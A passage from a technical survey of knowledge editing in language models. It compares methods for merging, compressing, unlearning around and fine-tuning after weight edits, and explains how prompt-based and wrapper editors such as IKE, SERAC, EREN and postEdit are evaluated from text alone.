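| Sum, shared covariance | 59.6 | 58.0 | 61.0 | 53.7 |
| Mean, shared covariance | 39.2 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.0 |
| Each language edited alone | 63.9 | 62.2 | 67.1 | 68.5 |

TSVM keeps only the strongest directions of each update and adjusts them to overlap less before adding the updates together. "Shared covariance" refers to a term in MEMIT's formula, $K_EK_E^T$, which makes the update smaller in directions that many edited keys use. Normally each language's update includes only its own keys in this term, but the shared version includes the keys of all 12 languages in every update.

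The toy case used to introduce MEMIT's formula suggests why this matters. In that case, one edit with the key $(2,0)$ and a preservation weight of 1 closed 0.8 of the gap. Suppose a fact has the same key and the same gap in all 12 languages. The plain sum of the 12 updates then overshoots, closing 9.6 times the gap, while their mean closes 0.8 of it. With the shared term, each update closes $4/(1+48) = 4/49$ of the gap, so their sum closes 48/49 and their mean 4/49. Real keys differ between languages, but these figures match the order of the four rules in every column.

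The plain sum's scores of zero again indicate broken models, since an unedited Llama model scores about 37% on ZsRE. The mean with shared covariance scores 39% to 42%, which may be little better than no editing. Scores for the unedited models would settle this, but Lee and colleagues do not report them.

The sum with shared covariance did best in three of the four columns. Because all 12 updates use the same covariance term, their sum within one layer equals the update MEMIT would compute for all 8,400 edits in one batch, so it is hardly a merge of independent edits. Merging therefore probably doesn't cause the remaining gap to editing each language alone, which is about four points for Llama with MEMIT. The gap could come from conflicts between languages or just from storing 12 times as many edits. A tester could tell these apart by making 8,400 edits in a single language.

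Organisations that can't show each other their edit requests can still combine them this way. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) gives the example of hospitals that correct clinical facts in a shared model. It describes an earlier method, CollabEdit, whose merging rule closely imitates making all the edits centrally, although the participants share only statistics about their keys. MEMIT's formula shows how this can work. If participant $i$ sends an update $\Delta_i$ and the matrix $K_iK_i^T$, a server can compute

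$$\Delta = \sum_i \Delta_i\,(\lambda K_0K_0^T + K_iK_i^T)\,\Big(\lambda K_0K_0^T + \sum_j K_jK_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

which is the single-batch update again.

*FedAlphaEdit* proves that a merge of this kind does not preserve AlphaEdit's protection of existing knowledge. Each participant's AlphaEdit update satisfies $\Delta_iK_0 = 0$, so it does not change the layer's outputs for the protected keys, and neither does a plain sum of such updates. But the extra matrices in the merging rule can make an update change those outputs. The paper therefore applies AlphaEdit's constraint to the server's merging rule as well.

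### What can be guaranteed before merging

Testing every combination of edits would take too long, so it would help to know in advance which ones will merge. *Will it Merge?* (2026) merges an update with various others and scores how well the first update's knowledge is retained. It finds that some updates' knowledge is retained much better than others'.

Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, instead looks for a mathematical guarantee. A collection of task vectors is $\varepsilon$-composable if merging raises the loss on each task by no more than $\varepsilon$ above the loss of that task's own model. Let $d_k = \theta(\lambda) - \theta_k$ be the distance and direction from task $k$'s model to the merged one. Let $H_k$ be the curvature of task $k$'s loss, which describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction around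 $\theta_k$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_k(\theta(\lambda)) - \mathcal{L}_k(\theta_k) \;\le\; \tfrac12\, d_k^T H_k d_k \;+\; \epsilon_g\lVert d_k\rVert \;+\; \tfrac{\rho}{6}\lVert d_k\rVert^3$$

Here $\epsilon_g$ limits the slope of the loss at $\theta_k$ (zero if training has reached a minimum), and $\rho$ limits how fast the curvature changes. The bound assumes the loss is smooth throughout a region containing all the models. If the loss is quadratic and each model is at its minimum, the last two terms disappear and the bound becomes an equality. The collection is then $\varepsilon$-composable exactly when $d_k^T H_k d_k \le 2\varepsilon$ for every task.

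Suppose a model has two weights, two task vectors are added to it with coefficients of 1, and the loss on task 1 has a curvature of 0.1 along the first weight and 4 along the second. Let $\tau_1 = (1,0)$. If $\tau_2 = (0,1)$, the vectors are orthogonal, but merging raises the loss on task 1 by 2. If $\tau_2 = (1,0)$, the vectors are identical, and the loss rises by only 0.05. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes the success of addition as relying on task vectors that occupy roughly orthogonal subspaces, but in this example orthogonality is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding interference.

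Moayedikia deals with whole tasks, but the formula also applies to a single fact in the two-key store. If the loss for the first fact is $\tfrac12\lVert Wk_1 - v_1\rVert^2$, adding the second update raises it by $\tfrac12c^2\lVert v_2\rVert^2$. The overlap between the keys therefore determines how much the stored value changes, but not whether the model still gives the right answer.

In practice, nobody can compute the full curvature of a large model, so Moayedikia replaced it with a statistic that the optimiser already keeps during training, and tested the prediction on 240 evaluations of merged BERT-base models, an older and much smaller kind of language model. The prediction had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the actual rise in loss, compared with 0.39 for the squared length of $d_k$, which ignores curvature. The statistic may be a poor substitute for the curvature, or the quadratic approximation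 may fail at this scale, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. On a toy classifier with 15 parameters, where exact calculation was possible, the full bound always held. The curvature term alone had a median error of 22% at a coefficient of 1.

Training can also limit interference without any knowledge of the other tasks. Moayedikia adds a penalty for moving in directions where the starting model's loss is sharply curved, and proves an upper bound on the curvature term that is inversely proportional to the penalty's strength. The proof assumes that no task's curvature exceeds the starting model's curvature statistic by more than a constant factor in any direction. Even then, a strong penalty stops training before it reaches the task's minimum, so the task's loss still has a slope at that point. In one strong penalty setting on the toy classifier, this slope contributed 22 times as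 much to the loss as the curvature did. Training that leaves the model unchanged also does well under the definition, as it does on locality scores.

### Two measures for changes of different kinds

Weight differences can't represent every combination. Compression, for instance, depends on the weights it receives, so compressing before an edit and compressing after it can produce different models. Kolbeinsson, O’Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, therefore apply two changes in both orders and compare the results. If $s_{AB}$ is the score after change A and then B, and $s_{BA}$ the score after the reverse order, their two measures are

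$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(s_{AB}, s_{BA}), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |s_{AB} - s_{BA}|$$

Suppose edit success is 0.70 when compression comes last and 0.90 when editing comes last. The order-free error is then 0.10 and the order sensitivity is 0.20. If edit success were 0.30 in both orders, the order sensitivity would be zero, even though the combination would work badly. The measures also have versions that cover a range of settings, such as different degrees of compression.

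The paper's printed formula for the order-free error uses the minimum, but its text describes the maximum, and only the maximum fits its results. For MEMIT with one compression method, the error is 0.05, which implies a score of 0.95, and the sensitivity is 0.24. If 0.95 were the lower of the two scores, the higher one would be 1.19, but a score cannot exceed 1.

### Edits and compression

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested 417 combinations of editing, compression and unlearning, mainly on Llama-3-8B. Each edited model received 50 edits from ZsRE, and they averaged the results over ten such batches. Of the four compression methods, Wanda and SparseGPT prune the model by setting some weights to zero, while AWQ and GPTQ quantise it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The table gives edit success, calculated from their two measures, with the operations in the better order and then in the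 worse one. Pruning removed 25% of the weights, and quantisation used 4 bits per weight.

| Compression | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.71 | 0.95 → 0.87 |
| SparseGPT | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.85 |
| AWQ | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 0.92 |
| GPTQ | 0.79 → 0.43 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.58 → 0.21 |

Compressing before editing generally worked better with pruning and AWQ, while editing first generally worked better with GPTQ. However, most of the compression methods required decompressing the model for editing and compressing it again afterwards, so these results don't show how well an edit works if the model isn't compressed again. Results on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat were similar except when editing was combined with compression, so the best order may not carry over to other models.

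These differences did not show up on general benchmarks. In the better order, every combination in the table scored between 58% and 60% on MMLU, and changing the order moved the score by at most two points.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues call MEMIT the most composable editor because it had the best result in 14 comparisons, against nine for fine-tuning and four for LoRA. But four of MEMIT's wins are for low order sensitivity on locality, where it scored only 0.03 or 0.04, so the order could make little difference. Without those four wins, MEMIT leads fine-tuning ten to nine. Its advantage is clearer on reworded questions, where it had the lowest order-free error with all four compression methods.

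### Edits and unlearning

Unlearning removes a whole area of knowledge, so this combination tests single facts alongside a much broader change. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had the models unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, and measured what remained with WMDP, a four-option test on which a successful method should score about 25%. They used three methods. Gradient ascent trains the model away from the unwanted text. Gradient difference does the same while training it to keep its answers on other data. RMU disturbs the model's internal states on the unwanted subjects. These are the edit success scores, again in the better order and then the worse one:

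| Unlearning method | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.99 → 0.32 | 0.93 → 0.53 | 1.00 → 0.44 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 |

LoRA combines perfectly with gradient ascent if judged only by order-free error, but applying the two in one of the orders erases every edit. That order is presumably the one with unlearning last.

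Unlearning with RMU also held up, with WMDP scores of 28% or 29%. Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that editing doesn't interfere with forgetting, apart from combinations with gradient ascent. Their results include one clear exception, a 24-point difference in the WMDP score depending on whether they applied LoRA or gradient difference first. They suggest that editing and unlearning usually coexist because the edits concern different subjects from the unlearned material. Editing facts about biology in a model that has unlearned hazardous biology would be a harder test.

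### Edits and later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new purpose after editing it. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) tested what happens to the edits, mostly on GPT-2 XL. They selected facts that the model knew with high confidence, changed 50 of them to false ones, and kept 100 others for comparison. They then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, other facts from CounterFact, sentiment classification or instruction following, after removing examples related to the edits. They counted a fact as retained if the first meaningful word the model wrote was the expected answer.

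All the edits worked at first, but fine-tuning generally erased more of them than of the model's original facts. About 80% of the original facts survived editing, and that share barely changed after fine-tuning. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT survived worst on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, where the fine-tuning data had the same format as the edits, ROME's edits survived best. Edits made with MALMEN, a learned editor related to MEND, survived about as well as the original facts on every task except the fourth. Wen and Zhang report a similar result for instruction training on Llama-3-8B.

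They conclude that edited knowledge is inherently different from knowledge learned in pre-training, but their comparison doesn't fully establish this. They chose original facts that the model held with a wide margin over other answers, but stopped each edit once its loss fell below a threshold. Edited facts may therefore have started with a smaller margin, and each also had to compete with a true answer the model had known well. Comparing edited and original facts with equal margins would test their explanation more fairly.

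Freezing layers during fine-tuning protected the edits. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48, edited facts survived as well as original ones. When they trained a window of five layers, the edits were damaged most if the window was centred on the edited layer. A developer who knows which layer was edited can therefore freeze it, but someone who receives an edited model without a record of its edits can't choose which layers to freeze as precisely.

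## Editing and testing with and without access to the model's internals

People can use many language models only through a chat window or a programming interface, so the tests they can run depend on what the interface returns. It may return only the written answer (black-box access) or also the probabilities of some tokens (grey-box access). Someone who has the weights (white-box access) can compute every measure.

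### What each measure needs

| Access the tester needs | Tests of the edited fact | Tests of other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Written text only | Exact match, string matching, LLM judge, running generated code, checking written reasoning | Share of answers that change, benchmarks with written answers, repetition |
| Some output probabilities | New answer against old, token match under teacher forcing | Neighbourhood score, top-$k$ overlap, perplexity |
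| The full distribution over next tokens | – | KL divergence |
| Weights or internal states | Linear probes, copying internal states between runs | Growth of the weights, shifts in the outputs for protected keys |

Some of these requirements are flexible. Token match under teacher forcing needs the model's top token after each correct prefix. An interface that continues a half-written answer one token at a time would provide this without any probabilities, but a chat window usually wouldn't. KL divergence needs every token's probability, but part of the distribution gives a lower limit. In the Montesquieu example, the probability of "French" fell from 0.6 to 0.4. If a tester sees only that number and treats all other answers as one, the divergence is

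$$0.6\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4\log\tfrac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.081$$

nats, compared with the true value of 0.105. Grouping answers can never raise the divergence, so the real change is at least this large.

A tester can also estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times, provided the model samples its answers. This works well for common answers but badly for rare ones. In the Grete Stern example, the new answer had a probability of 0.02 and the old one 0.01. The tester would need about 1,200 answers to separate these probabilities by two standard errors. The result would matter little to users, who would see one of these two names only 3% of the time.

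Testers can measure how much an edit damages a model's writing from the generated text alone. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) computes fluency as a weighted average of the entropies of two-token and three-token sequences in that text, where a lower value means more repetition. If each word is treated as one token for simplicity, "Horacio Coppola" written three times contains five pairs of neighbouring words but only two different ones, so the pair entropy is 0.97 bits. Six different words contain five different pairs, and the entropy is 2.32 bits. The same paper's locality measure needs more access because it is the share of token positions at which the edited model's prediction matches the original model's.

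*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts a written answer as correct only if, within 50 tokens, it contains the new answer and does not contain the old one. One reason is that an edited model may start with the new answer and later return to the old one, which ordinary string matching would miss. The stricter rule would also reject some correct answers, such as "Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola, not Man Ray".

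### Before, beside or after the model

An editor that works only through text changes a system built around the model. It can add to the prompt, send some questions elsewhere, or rewrite the model's answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Post-Processing Black Box Large Language Models for Knowledge Editing*, compare all three approaches on ChatGPT. One of their edits changes Marcel Maupi's nationality from French to Italian. The unedited model had answered "Marcel Maupi was a French national."

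| Editor | Where it acts | How it handles a question about the edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | Before the model | Adds the new fact and worked examples to the prompt | Italian. |
| SERAC | Beside the model | Sends the question and the edit to a smaller model | Marcel Maupi was Italian. |
| postEdit | After the model | Has a second model rewrite the original answer | Marcel Maupi was an Italian national. |

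*Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced IKE, which uses a prompt containing three kinds of worked example. "Copy" examples repeat a new fact, "update" examples apply it to a reworded question, and "retain" examples show a similar question whose answer should stay the same. If the edit concerns the newest iPhone, for instance, a retain example might give the newest iPad. On GPT-J, IKE's success rate was competitive with that of editors that change the weights, and it had fewer side effects. Zheng and colleagues also applied it to OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters.

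Retain examples only encourage the model to leave other facts alone. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) presents DR-IKE, which trains a small network to choose the examples. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that DR-IKE rewards this network only for successful edits, so it learns to discard the retain examples. Their own editor, MO-IKE, uses the reward

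$$r = s_{\text{edit}} - \lambda_1\,(1 - s_{\text{para}}) - \lambda_2\,(1 - s_{\text{retain}})$$

where each $s$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, on the edited question, a rewording and a question about a neighbouring fact. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the penalties. These are the percentages for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on CounterFact:

| Editor | Edit success | Generalisation | Neighbouring facts kept |
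|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 78.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| DR-IKE | 85.0 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| MO-IKE | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 |

With 300 test examples, chance could account for a difference of up to about eight points, so MO-IKE's lead over IKE on neighbouring facts is uncertain. Its lead over DR-IKE is clear and held up over five repetitions, in which MO-IKE averaged 63.4% and DR-IKE 41.0%. MO-IKE still fails on more than a third of neighbouring facts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the limits of learning from examples in a prompt.

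They describe this kind of editing as suited to black-box models, but their scores, like those in SERAC's dialogue test, are calculated from output probabilities, which they took from open models. A network trained to choose examples for Llama-3.2 worked as well on Mistral-7B as one trained on Mistral itself, with combined scores of 77.3 and 77.1. A user might therefore train the network on an open model and use it with a closed one.

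### How a gate protects unrelated answers

An editor that adds text before every question can change any answer. A gate limits this by first deciding whether a stored edit concerns the question. If none does, the system sends the plain question to the original model, whose weights and input are then exactly as they were before the edit. The edit can't affect that answer, so the chance that it changes the answer to an out-of-scope question is

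$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{gate opens}) \times P(\text{answer differs} \mid \text{gate opens})$$

EREN, from Chen and colleagues, uses the model as the gate. The first prompt contains the retrieved notes and instructs the model to flag them if they don't answer the question. If the model flags them, a second prompt repeats the question without the notes. To measure the gate's effect, Chen and colleagues also tested a version that answers in one step, always with the notes in the prompt. After 1,024 CounterFact edits to FLAN-T5-XL, the gated version kept 96.8% of the answers to unrelated questions, compared with 24.5% for the one-step version. Edit success was nearly the same, at 96.9% for the gated version and 98.4% for the one-step version.

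This gate depends on the model having been trained to follow instructions. On a T5 model without such training, the combined score was about half as high, mostly because irrelevant notes changed the answers. EREN also worked on GPT-3.5 through its API, though it scored lower than on FLAN-T5. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to exact-match scoring, which counts GPT-3.5's chatty replies as wrong.

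SERAC's gate is a separate classifier, so Mitchell and colleagues could measure its errors directly. The table gives its accuracy on their harder question-answering test and on a fact-checking test:

| Type of question | Question answering | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5 | 90.9 (easy and hard together) |
| In scope, hard | 85.5 | – |
| Out of scope, easy | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Out of scope, hard | 96.7 | 70.6 |

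On the fact-checking test, the gate wrongly opened for 29% of the hard out-of-scope claims. These claims often differ from an edit only in a detail such as a number. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two statements about coronavirus deaths in the United States, one giving 105,000 and the other 111,000. The classifier they used for question answering converts each text separately into a list of numbers, which can lose such details, and then compares the lists. A classifier that reads the edit and the question together works better but takes longer. In their fact-checking comparison, it reduced the share of changed out-of-scope answers from 24.7% to between 7% and 10%.

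When SERAC's gate opens by mistake, the answer is nearly always wrong. In the question-answering test, the small model behind the gate answered only 4.2% of the hard out-of-scope questions correctly, because it learned to answer from an edit and has little other knowledge.

The results also depend on the choice of test questions. Chen and colleagues trained SERAC on ZsRE and then tested it on CounterFact without further training. It kept 89.3% of the answers about neighbouring subjects but only 33.1% of the answers to other questions about the edited subject. EREN kept 97.0% and 95.9%, respectively. SERAC's classifier seems to have learned that a matching subject is enough to apply an edit. Adding similar but irrelevant questions to its training raised the share of same-subject answers it kept to 63.4%.

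Chen and colleagues also turned 512 edits into questions that begin "Is it true that". SERAC got every one wrong. After an edit about the British prime minister, for example, it answered "Boris Johnson" when it should have said yes. EREN got every one right, but the correct answer was yes every time, so a model that always answered yes would also score 100%.

### Scoring the edit and the style from text

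In a 2024 preprint, Song and colleagues present what they describe as the first evaluation framework for editing black-box models. It needs only the question and the written answers before and after editing. Two of its scores measure editing, and two measure retention, meaning how much of the rest of the answer stays the same. For example, an editor that turns a full sentence into "Italian." has made the edit but changed the style of the reply.

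Let $x$ be the question, $y_0$ the original answer and $y_e$ the edited one. Let $o$ and $o^*$ be the old and new objects, such as "French" and "Italian". For a question within the scope of the edit, textual editing checks which of them appears:

$$\text{TE} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[o^* \text{ in } y_e] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[o \text{ not in } y_e]$$

Semantic editing asks a language-inference model whether the question and answer together imply each fact. If $E(a, b)$ is 1 when text $a$ implies text $b$ and 0 otherwise, and $k$ and $k^*$ are the old and new facts written out, then

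$$\text{SE} = \tfrac12\,E(x \oplus y_e,\, k^*) + \tfrac12\,\big(1 - E(x \oplus y_e,\, k)\big)$$

The retention scores compare the two answers after a program has replaced the old object in $y_0$ and the new object in $y_e$ with the word "mask". Call the results $m_0$ and $m_e$:

$$\text{TR} = \text{ROUGE-1}(m_0, m_e), \qquad \text{SR} = \text{sim}(m_0, m_e)$$

ROUGE-1 measures how many single words two texts share. It is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the first text's words that occur in the second and the fraction of the second text's words that occur in the first. The function sim uses a small language model to measure how similar the texts are in meaning.

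For a question outside the edit's scope, the textual editing score is higher if the output contains the old object and lower if it contains the new one. The semantic editing score measures whether the new output still implies the original answer and does not imply the new fact. The retention scores compare the full answers without masking.

The scores for the Maupi edit, ignoring punctuation, are as follows:

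| Answer after editing | Textual editing | Textual retention |
|---|---|---|
| Italian. | 1 | 0.29 |
| Marcel Maupi was Italian. | 1 | 0.80 |
| Marcel Maupi was an Italian national. | 1 | 0.83 |
| Marcel Maupi was a French national. | 0 | 0.83 |

The first three answers get the same score for textual editing, while retention distinguishes the bare word from the sentences. The third answer is an ideal edit, but its retention is only 0.83 because "a" became "an". The unedited answer in the last row scores just as well on retention, so retention is meaningful only alongside edit success.

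Retention can also favour the worse of two edits. Another of Song and colleagues' edits changes where the band I Am Kloot formed from Manchester to Bilbao. The original answer said Manchester, England, and postEdit changed this to Bilbao, Spain. The edited answer scores 0.88 for textual retention because "England" became "Spain". An editor that wrote "Bilbao, England" would score the maximum of 1.

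### What the postEdit comparison found

Song and colleagues used 1,500 questions from CounterFact, with 500 each for the edited questions, rewordings and questions outside the scope. The base model was a 2023 version of ChatGPT. These are the averages over the three kinds of question, in percent:

| Editor | Textual editing | Textual retention |
|---|---|---|
| IKE | 88.5 | 22.0 |
| SERAC | 93.0 | 56.4 |
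| postEdit | 97.0 | 92.7 |

Song and colleagues kept only questions that the unedited model had answered with the expected fact. Without editing, the model would therefore fail on the edited questions and their rewordings, pass on the rest, and score about 33% on textual editing. The three editors therefore all made most of the edits and differ mainly in retention.

postEdit has a built-in advantage on retention because it alone starts from the original answer. Its second model, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, reads the question, the closest stored edit and the original answer. It then either rewrites the answer or outputs the word "retain", which leaves the answer unchanged. SERAC's smaller model never sees the original answer, so it can't preserve its wording except by chance.

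IKE's low score may come largely from its examples, since examples that answer with a bare name would teach the model to do the same. Song and colleagues found that giving only the new fact in the prompt preserved style better than IKE did, although IKE succeeded on more of the edits. They didn't test IKE with full-sentence examples, so 22.0% doesn't establish a limit on what prompting can achieve.

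Song and colleagues also used their editing scores to select postEdit's training data. GPT-4 rewrote answers to serve as training examples, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that did not score a perfect 1 on both textual and semantic editing. This trained postEdit towards the scores they later used to judge it. The filter's effect seems small. Without it, average semantic editing fell from 94.7% to 93.5%, and semantic retention stayed at 95.9%. They don't report how the filter affected textual editing, where postEdit led SERAC by only four points.

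People rated 300 outputs to check the scores. The average of the two retention scores correlated at 0.93 with human ratings of retention, and the average of the two editing scores correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of editing. The editing scores alone correlated at 0.54 with people's overall ratings, and all four scores together correlated at 0.84. Raters evidently cared about the rest of the answer as well as the edited fact, at least when their instructions covered both.

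Song and colleagues also applied the editors, without retraining them, to PaLM 2 and LLaMA2-70B-chat, and postEdit still did best. IKE did much worse on the LLaMA model, which often refused to answer in line with an edit that contradicted its own knowledge. An editor such as postEdit, which revises the model's output afterwards, doesn't need the model to answer in line with the edit.

### Testing locality from written answers

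A tester who sees only text can't tell whether a gate opened. Most chat models also sample their words, so answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the edit, and even a perfect gate would seem to change some of them. The tester should therefore first run the unedited model more than once on the same prompts and compare its answers.

Suppose a tester asks the unedited model 300 out-of-scope questions twice, and 24 answers differ (8%). The tester then asks the edited system the same questions, and 33 answers differ from the first run (11%). If we treat the two rates as independent, the three-point excess has a standard error of 2.4 points, so it could easily be chance. The tester would need about 760 questions for an excess of this size to reach two standard errors.

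A comparison of these two rates can still miss a real change. If a model gives answers with probabilities $p_i$, two runs agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. If the edited model's probabilities are $q_i$, it agrees with the original with probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$. Suppose the original model outputs "French" 60% of the time and "Latin" 40%, and the edited model always outputs "French". Two runs of the original agree 52% of the time, while a run of the original and a run of the edited model agree 60% of the time. The disagreement rate is lower between the two models than between runs of the original, even though the edit changed the model's behaviour considerably.

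Running the edited system twice as well solves this. The tester can then combine three agreement rates:

$$\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i q_i^2 - 2\sum_i p_i q_i = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

In the example, this gives $0.52 + 1 - 1.20 = 0.32$. The result is zero only if the edit left every answer's probability unchanged. Two runs give a very noisy estimate for a single question, but averaging over many questions reduces the noise. If the answers are full sentences, the tester needs a judge to decide which ones mean the same thing.

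The provider of a hosted model may also update it between the two rounds of testing. Alternating between the edited and unedited systems, question by question, prevents such an update from looking like an effect of the edit.

If the tester can turn sampling off and the unedited model repeats itself exactly, any difference counts as a change. Finding none still doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If an edit changes a share $r$ of answers, $n$ independent questions show no change with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

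$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no changes in 300 questions, the true rate could still be about 1%. A tester who wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 questions.

The questions must also be independent and include ones about the edited subject. If a tester asks ten questions about each of 30 edits, and a faulty edit tends to cause errors on all ten, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 300. The limit then rises to nearly 10%. Three hundred random questions also provide little evidence about questions on the edited subject, where SERAC failed. In Mitchell and colleagues' test, SERAC's gate wrongly opened for 3.3% of the hard out-of-scope questions. At that rate, a sample of 30 such questions would contain no errors 37% of the time.

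A tester who sees only text generated without sampling can't detect changes in probability that leave the top answer unchanged. To detect them, the tester has to sample repeatedly or get access to the probabilities.

### Comparing editors on equal terms

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, call in-context editing the most effective method at the time. The strength of that claim depends on how researchers compare it with editing the weights. Chen and colleagues list both kinds of editor side by side after 1,024 edits in sequence, with these percentages for question answering:

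| Editor | Access needed | Edit success | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | Weights | 17.0 | 0.4 |
| MEND | Weights | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | Weights | 17.2 | 7.3 |
| SERAC | Text only | 96.9 | 51.4 |
| EREN | Text only | 96.9 | 96.8 |

The gap is very large, but the comparison is uneven. EREN edited FLAN-T5-XL, while ROME edited GPT-2 XL, an older model that wasn't trained to follow instructions. ROME and MEND also weren't built for long sequences of edits, and Chen and colleagues left out MEMIT because it normally applies edits in one batch. Weight editors that protect earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, came later. Chen and colleagues say the weight editors should not count as baselines, because those editors have access to the model's parameters.

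Pohl and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running MEMIT, LoRA and prompt-based editors on the same two models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, with the same edits. But those models weren't trained to follow instructions either, which probably put the prompt-based editors at a disadvantage. In the depth-of-belief tests, neither prompting nor direct weight edits implanted facts deeply.

A tester can compare editors more fairly on an open model by giving one editor access to the weights and withholding it from the other. Both editors would receive the same edits, and the tester would score only the written answers. Song and colleagues note that their framework also suits editors with access to the weights, but they didn't examine this in depth, so these scores have largely not been used to measure how weight editing affects style.

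A fair comparison also has to cover differences that accuracy doesn't show:

| | Prompting (IKE, EREN) | SERAC | postEdit | Weight editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work for each question | Search and a longer prompt | Search and gate | Search and a second model | None |
| Edit text sent to the model's provider | Yes | No | No | No, if editing happens locally |
| Behaviour without the wrapper | As before the edit | As before the edit | As before the edit | Edited |

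Context length matters most for prompting. If each edit takes 15 tokens, putting 1,000 of them in the prompt adds 15,000 tokens to every question. EREN instead retrieves five notes, so its prompts stay short as the notebook grows. Its combined score fell by less than 4% as the number of edits rose from one to 1,024. However, the search can miss the relevant edit. A follow-up such as "And where was he born?" doesn't name the subject, so a search based on that question alone may not find the edit.

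A weight editor runs once, while a wrapper adds a little computation to every question. Mitchell and colleagues found that SERAC raised the time for an out-of-scope question from 87 to 92 milliseconds on T5-large. In-scope questions took only 31 milliseconds because the smaller model answered them. On fact-checking, where the base model was small and the gate more elaborate, the time rose from 7 to 19 milliseconds and memory use from 0.44 to 1.18 gigabytes. Each stored edit takes only about 3 kilobytes, so almost all the extra memory goes to the gate and the second model.

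The fastest program in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* took nine hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. A wrapper that adds five milliseconds per question would take up the same amount of time after about 6.5 million questions. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and experiments, but it shows why a ranking by total time depends on how many questions people ask. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* reports the extra parameters and the time per question alongside its accuracy scores, though it compares only prompt-based editors.

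Editors that keep their edits outside the model's prompt are better for privacy. A hospital that corrects a fact through IKE or EREN sends the correction to the model's provider whenever a question triggers it. The postEdit editor rewrites the model's answer on the user's side, so the provider sees only the question and the original answer. However, Song and colleagues obtained the rewritten answers for training postEdit by sending the training edits to GPT-4, so an organisation that trained it in the same way on private edits would disclose them.

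A weight edit stays in every copy of the edited model, but later fine-tuning can erase it, as Wen and Zhang found. An edit stored in a wrapper doesn't depend on the base model's weights and can often survive a change of model. When Mitchell and colleagues moved SERAC between T5 models, edit success stayed above 99% on the easier question-answering test and above 92% on the harder one. Adding SERAC's edits one at a time also produces the same system as adding them together, because each edit is added to a list.

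The stored edit has no effect if someone reaches the model without the wrapper, for example through another application that calls the same interface. Deleting a stored edit restores the original behaviour, which makes mistakes easy to undo. A tester can check whether an edit depends on the wrapper by asking the edited questions through the full system and then through the base model alone. For IKE, SERAC, EREN and postEdit, edit success on the base model alone should fall to the unedited model's level.
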